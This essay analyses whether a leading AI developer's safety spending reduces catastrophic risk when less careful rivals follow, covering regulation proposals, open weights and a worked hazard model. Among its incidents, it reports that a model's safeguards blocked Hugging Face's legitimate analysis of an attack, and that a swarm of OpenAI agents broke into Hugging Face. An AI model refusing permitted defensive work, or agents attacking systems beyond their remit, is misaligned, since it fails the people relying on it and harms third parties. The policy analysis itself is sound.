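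In Pilz and colleagues' model, followers eventually pass any fixed level of performance. Containment can therefore last only if the level needed to cause harm keeps rising as the leader's systems strengthen the world's defenses. This requires better performance to remain useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little left to gain on that task. If designing a pathogen has a similar ceiling, followers will reach it too, and a leader whose model is far more capable in general may have no advantage in pathogen design.

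### The race to the top

Another argument for safety spending is that it changes what other developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic aims to make AI companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". According to his November essay, companies can adopt safety techniques that a rival has published, and detailed public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the industry. New hires, in his example, give other employers a reason to match good practices. Customers and journalists sometimes add to the pressure. Amodei says "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

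Legislators may respond as well. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A company that already follows a practice can also show lawmakers that the practice is affordable.

Under the weakest-link rule, a leader's spending could do the most good by setting an example that might raise the lowest level of protection. This depends on the least careful developer responding, which competition does not ensure. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that customers push companies to fix unreliable models, sometimes within days, but distinguishes this pressure from getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. Meta, for instance, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own.

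Competition can also discourage some protections. Amodei says that Anthropic's biology filters block enough legitimate work that competitors advertise looser limits. Customers benefit from a more reliable model, but a filter against biological weapons mostly protects other people, and customers notice it only when it blocks their work. We should therefore expect a race to the top to improve reliability more than protection against misuse, where the futility argument is strongest.

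The drawback, as Mowshowitz said, is that by racing, Anthropic also gets other companies to race toward more powerful AI. Amodei partly agrees. He told Calvin that a company at the frontier has far more influence on others, and he conceded in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The question is which effect is larger. If Anthropic's example leads its rivals to adopt a protection a year earlier, but its competition also brings forward by a year the capability that the protection guards against, nothing has been gained. And if the protection isn't good enough when it arrives, the world has lost a year in which somebody might have found a better one.

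By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that investing in prevention was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

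### Using a lead without losing it

A leader that spends heavily on safety may use up the lead that makes the spending worthwhile. How quickly it does so depends on which safety measures it pays for. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimated that the main American safety bills of 2025, which covered testing, disclosure and whistleblower protection, would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. Outside audits and a system for tracking chips might add another 1%. He estimated that America had ten times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of one to two years, and calculated that these costs would reduce the ratio to about 9.8 to one. If the lead in time grows with the logarithm of that ratio, America would lose three to six days.

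Delays set a developer back more, but how much depends on what it delays. A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it can go on training the next one and may keep much of its technical lead. If it stops training, its lead shrinks. A developer that is six months ahead and pauses for four has two months left, which may be enough to warn people but leaves little time to contain anyone else's systems. Pilz and colleagues also warn that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety before capability, while the ability to build an uncontrollable model would keep spreading.

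Alexander would prefer a global pause. His fallback, which he calls "Plan C", is for careful companies to build the largest lead they can and use it to pause together when AI is close to becoming dangerously superhuman. During the pause, they would work on making one system as safe as possible, then release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander gave a really good version of this plan more than a 90% chance. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. Alexander explained that he puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and the risk under a really good version of the plan at a little less than half that. This doesn't answer Habryka, who was asking whether the work can be done in that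 time.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is in practice the same as the plans of people who simply want their side to win, because both call for the good side to accelerate now. He would rather judge a plan by what happens if everybody adopts it. If every developer that considers itself careful speeds up to secure a lead, their efforts largely cancel out and dangerous AI arrives sooner.

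The "SURA" in both titles stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the strategy Alexander was criticizing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a limited version of it. A leading company would announce that it had stopped research on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals did not follow. This would limit how much of its lead it could lose while waiting to see whether they did. But the company would have to judge their response from ambiguous evidence, and Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence.

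## Two other answers: bind every developer, or widen access

In Irving's plan, a company that pauses has to guess how its rivals will respond. A law covering all of them would remove much of that guesswork and could directly raise the minimum level of protection. Amodei now argues for such laws. Many companies that build or use open-weight models think people are safer when defenders, researchers and small firms can get advanced models too. Both camps reject the choice between one company paying for safety by itself and not paying, and they disagree most about open weights.

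### Slowing the followers without a ban

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He thought a ban would miss the two dangers that worry him most. The first is an authoritarian government that builds the world's most powerful models and uses them for conquest or repression. It could train such a model in secret and never publish it. The second is misuse by attackers, along with badly aligned models. Open weights may well make this second danger worse, but few attackers are legitimate American businesses, so a ban that applies to businesses would hardly affect attackers.

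Amodei also proposed that the United States stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Chip controls and action against distillation would slow followers down without making them any more careful. In Pilz and colleagues' model, if chip controls halve the computing power a follower can use, its lag grows by however long training costs take to halve. The controls would therefore add a year if costs halve every year, but only three months if they halve that quickly. Distillation shortens the lag again, because it needs much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.

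Testing is the only one of the three that would raise the lowest level of protection. Amodei says it would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-built biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

A testing law could also stop developers from publishing some models, even though Amodei opposes a ban on open models as a category. Suppose a closed model and an open one could both help someone make a biological weapon. The closed model might pass because its developer can filter requests and close accounts. The open model should fail unless its developer can show that its protections will survive modification. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends tiers of release, with publication only where credible evidence shows that developers can mitigate the risks.

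An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that the American government's review of new models should include open ones. It addresses the objection that safety controls on open models are pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. This ease of removal is a good reason not to rely on a test of the model's refusals. Testers could remove the refusals themselves and measure what the model can then do.

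### From three steps to five principles

Amodei proposed a broader plan in September because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company would admit embedded outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment.

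The second step may violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. A court may see an agreement to slow down that way. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so companies may need the government's involvement or a new law.

In November, Amodei outlined what a law should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) both list his principles:

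- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- For a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
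- An agency would set safety and security requirements for given levels of capability, and block models that reached a level without meeting them.

The last principle goes beyond Amodei's June proposal. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground if they are unsafe. Under the November plan, the agency could also stop a model that posed no imminent danger if its protections had fallen behind its abilities.

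Amodei's reason for wanting a law is close to the weakest-link rule. He wrote that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals operate safely, one company's defection is enough to endanger the public. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period on its own, far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. A company can presumably accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait as well.

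Some critics think these rules would hold every developer to too low a standard. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval could give companies a "stamp of approval" while they carried on dangerously. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

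Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would be effective. He doesn't know how to specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game if they chose to. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to constrain the least willing company, because the developers that follow the spirit of the rule are mostly the ones that needed it least.

### Which developers the rules reach

Anthropic's proposal might miss the least careful developer. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework Anthropic published in June would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These limits exempt startups, but they would also exempt a small laboratory that built a dangerous model cheaply and earned little because it gave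 the weights away. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, so it proposes to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually switch to measures of capability.

Existing laws have similar gaps. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Hot Air puts the threshold in the California and New York laws at 10²⁶ operations. The New York law's main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. Size and revenue thresholds apply regardless of a developer's nationality or whether it publishes its weights, so these laws could in principle cover a large Chinese developer.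 But a state has little power to enforce them against a company that has no staff or assets there and whose model is downloaded and run on someone else's server.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is voluntary. In December, Reuters named six companies, all American, that had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

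Of existing laws, the EU's AI Act most clearly covers foreign developers. It applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based, and its open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. Developers of those models must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, secure them and report serious incidents, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* explains. The accompanying code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, so a Chinese developer that declines to sign it must still meet the Act's requirements, although enforcing them against a company with no European business would be hard.

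Governments can more easily regulate the companies that host open-weight models for others. Amazon and Microsoft can offer Chinese models to their customers, and a government could require both companies to offer only models that have passed a test. That would protect the customers, but an attacker who already has a model's weights and the hardware to run them could ignore the requirement.

The case for binding every developer depends on reaching the one that would otherwise do least, or on slowing it enough that the others have time to prepare. If three developers have protections at 9, 6 and 1, and a law forces the first two up to 10, the weakest-link level stays at 1. The leaders may also lose some of their lead. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls, blocks on China's remote use of data centers, better security for model weights and action against distillation.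 This could preserve the lead, but the third developer's protections would stay at 1 until there is an agreement with China or the developer chooses to strengthen them.

### Paying for someone else's safety

A leading developer that can't compel a careless rival to adopt safeguards might still pay for them. Economists have shown that in a weakest-link problem, where everyone's protection depends on the party that contributes least, the better-off party sometimes does best by spending its money on that party.

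Suppose each unit of protection costs $10 million at any developer, and the leader values each unit of shared protection at $25 million. The leader starts with 9 units and the other two developers with 6 and 1. The leader gains nothing by buying itself a tenth unit, because shared protection is only as high as the weakest developer's. It does gain by paying to raise the weakest developer from 1 to 6, since each of those units adds $25 million of value. After that, it has to pay for two developers, at $20 million per unit of shared protection, which is still worthwhile until all three are at 9. The leader has then spent $110 million for protection it values at $200 million.

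The result depends on how many careless developers there are. If three developers were at 1, rather than just a single developer, the first step up would cost $30 million and the leader would keep its money. A developer might also cut its own safety budget once it expected someone else to pay, or spend the money it was given on making its models more capable. Giving it a finished tool would be safer than giving it cash.

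Anthropic seems unlikely to send money to Z.ai, and American officials would surely object if it did. Publishing research is more realistic, and its cost to the leader doesn't rise with the number of careless developers. Amodei's July post cites work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which he thinks may be a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If such a method works and costs almost nothing to adopt, it could improve safety more under the weakest-link rule than further filters on Anthropic's own models, though followers would still have to choose to use it.

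Governments could pay as well. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. However, offering a safer model doesn't raise the minimum level of safety, because attackers can keep using an unsafe one. The policy would do more for honest users. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that American testers found agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to fall under an attacker's control than agents built on leading American models. A business that switched to an open-weight model more resistant to these attacks would be safer, even if attackers kept using unsafe models.

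### Wide access as protection

On July 24, 2026, companies including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The letter had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

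The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that outsiders can find and fix flaws in models they can examine, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also expect open weights to lower prices and free customers from dependence on one supplier.

Hugging Face had just had an experience that supports the first argument. When OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, its security team asked a leading American model to help analyze the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The team turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it could run itself. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNBC and Fortune that attackers ignore guardrails and that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (reported in ECNS, *U.S.' restriction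 on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals*, 2026).

The incident shows that a careful developer's filters can hinder the people they are meant to protect, but it is weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could repair their software, and a developer could similarly approve security teams in advance and loosen the filters for them. Delangue would reply that such programs favor the biggest companies, and that a small firm in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval. The added benefit of wide access therefore depends on how quickly and fairly closed developers can admit legitimate defenders.

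It also depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from the same model. If publication helps a hospital find and repair its security flaws faster than it helps criminals exploit them, people are safer even though the criminals have the model too. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might weaponize a virus quickly while a defense took years. The signatories' claim has to hold for each dangerous ability a model has, because a developer can't publish only the parts that help defenders.

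Delangue argues in Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars* that letting everyone examine AI is more responsible than taking a few laboratories at their word. Open-source software is an imperfect precedent. When users install a fix for a program, attackers lose a way in, but an attacker can keep using an old copy of a model after its safeguards are repaired. Weights also leave out much of what an inspector would want to know. Landay, quoted by Stanford HAI, says that open weights let people run a model, but that trusting and improving it requires fully open source, which hardly any American or Chinese laboratory provides.

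The argument about concentration doesn't depend on the balance between attackers and defenders. Even if closed models prevented more crime, a handful of companies might fail together, abuse their power or hand it to a government. Amodei shares part of this concern. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he warned that AI could let dangerous actors seize power by surprise, and proposed legal limits on how states use it. Open weights would be a further check only if enough people outside the leading companies had the hardware to run strong models and the published models were nearly as good as the best. The signatories would also have to show that this protection is worth the extra misuse.

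Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* summarizes a proposal by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer that borrows from both camps. The leading American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Gupta and colleagues would grant it to developers that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model passes independent risk tests. Defenders would get American models at least as good as the Chinese ones that attackers can download, though not necessarily as good as the best closed models.

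To succeed, the released models would have to beat their Chinese competitors, be safe enough to publish and not give away the developers' most valuable secrets. The Manhattan Institute concedes that few models may meet all three requirements. The faster Chinese developers advance, the more capable an American release must be to compete, and the harder it may become to pass the risk tests.

### Who gains from the rules

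Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open-weight ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than new ones. Hot Air alleges that the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan belong to the same social and financial network as Anthropic.

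Other critics accept that the fears are sincere. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls to slow down was "very suspicious", but that she thought the companies had both safety and commercial concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, also thinks many of the views are genuine, but he worries that companies will form a "safety cartel" if governments let them write the rules.

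Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would shield American developers from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He also says the regulation Anthropic supports applies entirely or mainly to frontier companies. The revenue and spending limits in the June framework largely support this, since the companies that would pay for testing are mostly Anthropic and its biggest rivals. He wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules, which a firm seeking protection would be unlikely to request.

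The charge is stronger against chip controls and action against distillation, because these fall on Anthropic's foreign competitors and burden Anthropic very little. According to an article in Just Security, Anthropic's position seems to target Chinese models while sparing other open ones. That distinction fits Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments but not his fear of misuse, because an attacker can also strip the refusals from a French or American open-weight model. His third measure, testing, would apply equally to all these models.

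The signatories of the July letter have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing them. Most of the arguments in this debate come from interested parties, so self-interest is a weak reason to dismiss any one of them. It is a better reason to keep companies from choosing their own evaluators or setting their own thresholds.

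Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI suspects that Anthropic's interest lies in weak rules. He likes Amodei's November essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that Congress should not override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

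## What one developer's spending buys: a worked calculation

Much of the disagreement about a careful developer's safety spending is over how long the leader is the only one with a dangerous capability, whether attackers can switch to another model, and whether followers depend on the leader's work. A simple calculation can illustrate how much each of these matters. Its inputs are invented, so its results are not forecasts.

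### The setup

Suppose that at time 0 a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through an attack on a power grid, and releases the model at once. Followers without safeguards reach the same capability L years later. Society is prepared at time T, when grid operators have fixed enough flaws that the capability no longer adds any danger.

Until then, an unguarded model has a hazard h, the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The leader's spending removes a fraction e of the hazard from its own model. Let h be 4%, T be three years and e be 0.9. The leader's guarded model then has a hazard of 0.4% a year.

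Without any spending on safeguards, a hazard of 4% a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over three years. The probability of a catastrophe is slightly lower, because the 4% applies in the second and third years only if no catastrophe has happened already. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of P = 1 − exp(−H), which gives 11.3%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same conversion in a much larger model of a leading country and a follower.

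L is the time followers will need to reach the leader's current capability. Published estimates usually measure instead how long ago the leader had the capability followers have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. They are equal if followers retrace the leader's path at the leader's speed, but a follower short of chips might take longer.

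### If attackers can switch models

Under the weakest-link rule, one unguarded model is enough to expose everyone. For the first L years, attackers have only the leader's guarded model, and the hazard is (1 − e)h. From then until T they can use a follower's model, and the hazard is h whatever the leader does. The cumulative hazard is therefore:

(1 − e)hL + h(T − L) = h(T − eL)

Without spending it would be hT, so the leader's safeguards remove a share eL/T of the total.

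With a lag of three months, the guarded model contributes 0.004 × 0.25 = 0.001. The remaining 2.75 years at 4% a year contribute 0.110. The total is 0.111, 7.5% less than 0.12, so the probability of a catastrophe falls from 11.3% to 10.5%.

This small reduction might still be worth paying for. If the catastrophe would cost the world $100 billion, cutting its probability by 0.8 percentage points is worth about $800 million. The leader would receive little of that benefit, so it may not want to pay even when the spending is worthwhile for the world as a whole.

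Making the leader's safeguards perfect would raise the share removed only from 7.5% to 8.3%. Keeping the old safeguards and lengthening the lag by one month would raise it to 10%. A leader that believes in the weakest-link rule should therefore consider ways to lengthen the lag, such as better protection against theft of its weights, before it pays for another layer of filters.

### If each developer adds to the danger

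Now suppose attackers use whichever model they already have an account with, or the harm comes from accidents in each developer's own systems. The total hazard is still h once followers arrive, but the leader's model accounts for only a share s of it. This is the summation case. The leader's safeguards act on the whole hazard before the followers arrive and on its own share afterwards, so the share removed is:

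e(L + s(T − L))/T

If s is 0.4 and the lag is three months, the leader is responsible for all of the hazard for the first 0.25 years and 40% of it for the remaining 2.75. That adds up to 1.35 years of the full hazard. Safeguards remove 90% of that, or 1.215 years, which is 40.5% of the three-year total.

| Lag | Hazard removed, weakest link | Hazard removed, summation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36% |
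| 3 months | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| 6 months | 15% | 45% |
| 18 months | 45% | 63% |
| 3 years | 90% | 90% |

The shorter the lag, the more it matters which rule is right. With a three-month lag, the same spending achieves more than five times as much under summation as under weakest link. With an 18-month lag, it achieves only 1.4 times as much. With a three-year lag, the two rules give the same result, because society is ready by the time the followers arrive.

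Safety spending can reduce the hazard even when the lag is short. If followers arrive immediately, the leader still removes 36% of the hazard under summation, because its own users or systems would have caused much of the harm. A smaller developer would remove less. With a three-month lag, one that accounted for only a tenth of the later hazard would remove about 16%. If half the danger follows each rule, the original leader removes 24%.

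### Delaying the release

Suppose the leader also holds back its finished model for six months. The weakest-link rule applies, the lag would be three months without the delay, and society still needs three years from time 0 to prepare. Assume also that the model does no harm while it stays inside the company, though in practice someone could steal it or it could cause an accident there.

If followers do their own research, they arrive in month 3 whether or not the leader delays. Nobody outside the leader's company has the capability until then, and attackers have an unguarded model for the remaining 2.75 years. The delay lowers the cumulative hazard only from 0.111 to 0.110, because it removes only the small risk from the leader's own guarded model during the first three months. It also leaves the market to the followers for the next three months.

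If followers copy the leader, they need its model before they can train on its outputs or study how it behaves. They arrive three months after its release, in month 9. The hazard is zero for the first six months. The guarded model adds 0.001 over the next three months, and an unguarded model adds 0.090 over the last 2.25 years. The total is 0.091, which is a probability of 8.7%. The delay removes 0.020, more than twice the 0.009 that the safeguards removed without the delay.

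The two assumptions lead to different views about slowing down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down "will pull ahead". That would follow if Chinese developers made progress independently, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they depend heavily on American work. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk calls this dependence "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. It includes distillation, buying training data months later at a lower price, reading about promising techniques and stealing secrets. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly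 depends on copying American AI* compares it to water-skiing, in which the skier may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

Real followers presumably both copy the leader and do their own research. Suppose copying gets them to the capability three months after the leader's release, but their own research would get them there by month 8 without copying. Each of the first five months of delay then holds them back by a month, and a sixth gains almost nothing. The useful length of a delay depends on how far behind the followers would be if they couldn't copy, which is harder to observe than how far behind they are.

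In Gan's model, the mixture changes more gradually. Each month, the follower advances by an amount a through its own research, plus a fraction δ of the remaining gap through what spreads out of the leading country. If the leader stops improving its systems, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. If its research speed stays constant and it is G behind when the leader stops, it catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months. In Gan's illustrative scenario, which also lets research speed up, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, compared with six for a follower that had kept pace through its own research alone.

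It is less clear what prompts other developers to start catching up. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* describes "four minute mile" effects, in which other developers see that a breakthrough is possible and put a lot of effort into reproducing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. An announcement may have some of the same effect. When Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do, rivals as well as defenders learned that those capabilities were possible.

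But if the leader says nothing, society may not start preparing until the model comes out. T then moves from three years to three and a half, and the cumulative hazard with copying followers goes back up to 0.111, so the delay only postpones the danger. The delay helps only if the leader warns the people who run the power grid without showing its rivals how to build the model.

The delay also has to postpone the capability itself. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, may not postpone it much because the company's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modeling by the AI Futures Project in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the example above, three days would remove about 0.0003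 from the cumulative hazard even if every follower copied. This figure doesn't include any improvements to security and alignment, which were Anthropic's main reason for the delay.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes only one leader. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose a second company reaches the capability at time 0 with safeguards that remove only half the hazard. Under the weakest-link rule, attackers use the second company's model, so the first company's better safeguards add nothing to overall protection. For a delay to work, both companies would have to wait, because followers could otherwise copy the second company's release.

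The model also fixes the date when society is ready. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a study of when competing firms would slow down by themselves, similarly assumes that the level of AI that is safe to build rises at a constant rate, whatever the firms do. But Pilz and colleagues argue that a leader may be able to use its more advanced models to build defenses. Under the weakest-link rule with a three-month lag, the leader's safeguards reduce the hazard as much as society being ready 2.7 months sooner would. If the leader could use its head start to get the grid repaired a year early, that would reduce the hazard over four times as much as the safeguards do.

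Finally, the model ignores displacement, in which a developer that holds back loses ground to its rivals. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives this as the reason no company wants to slow down first. Suppose the leader loses its position because of the six-month delay, and a careless rival is first to the next dangerous capability. Under the weakest-link rule, the old leader's safeguards then remove nothing from that second danger, whereas they would have removed 0.009 if it had stayed ahead. If followers do their own research, the delay gained only 0.001, so it did harm overall. If they copy the leader, the delay gained 0.020, which is more than the loss, and they are less likely to overtake the leader. The displacement argument against delays is therefore much stronger when followers can do their own research.

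Gan's model, which covers loss of control over AI and other catastrophic failures, allows for this kind of harm. In its scenario, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the leading country's AI, considered alone, from 75% to 65%, but raises the chance of one from either country's AI from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when the systems are most dangerous, giving the follower time to catch up. These percentages come from assumed inputs too, but they show how a rule that makes one developer safer can increase the overall risk.

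Gan's results also depend heavily on what happens after one country develops AI that outperforms top human experts. A 12-month pause by the leader for safety research lowers the overall risk from 80% to 29% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The second case resembles the weakest-link problem.

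Evidence can narrow down many of these inputs, including how far behind the followers are and how much of their progress comes from copying. It can also help establish whether a model's safeguards survive once other people can alter it, whether harm comes mainly from the least guarded model or the most capable one, and whether rivals do the same or take advantage when one developer holds back.

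## How far behind are the followers?

In the worked example, one more month of lag did more good than making the leader's safeguards perfect. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ partly because the lag varies between kinds of work and partly because people measure it differently.

### Reading a lag off two curves

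Suppose a test scores every model on one scale. A chart shows the best closed score so far as one line and the best open score so far as another, and each line stays flat until somebody releases a better model of that kind. The lag on a given day is the number of days since a closed model first scored at least as high as that day's best open score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows daily until the next open release, figures taken on release days are lower than averages over time. Amazon's Ergo,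 the best American open-weight model, scored 323, level with Fable 5, and was 177 days behind.

The 14 points between Ergo and K3.1 Pro correspond to 84 days, so a small error in a score can move a lag by months. Epoch AI allows for such errors in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last day on which the best closed model was not clearly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations from randomly resampled test results. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher.

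### Hacking tests and long tasks

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of the same index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, scored 157 and 162. Measured from October, GLM-5.3 is therefore six to seven months behind, although some of the scores are based on only a few tests. Z.ai had published the weights by about the end of August, so the lag at release was nearly two months shorter.

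AISI ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

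Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The report uses METR's measure of ability, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

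The worked example depends on the forward-looking gap, which is the time open models would take to reach the leaders' current level, rather than the backward-looking gap above. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. They are 0.8 doublings behind, so they would need about 3.1 months.

### Tuning, cost and unreleased models

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to what a user would notice, because developers can tune a model to public benchmarks more easily than to private ones.

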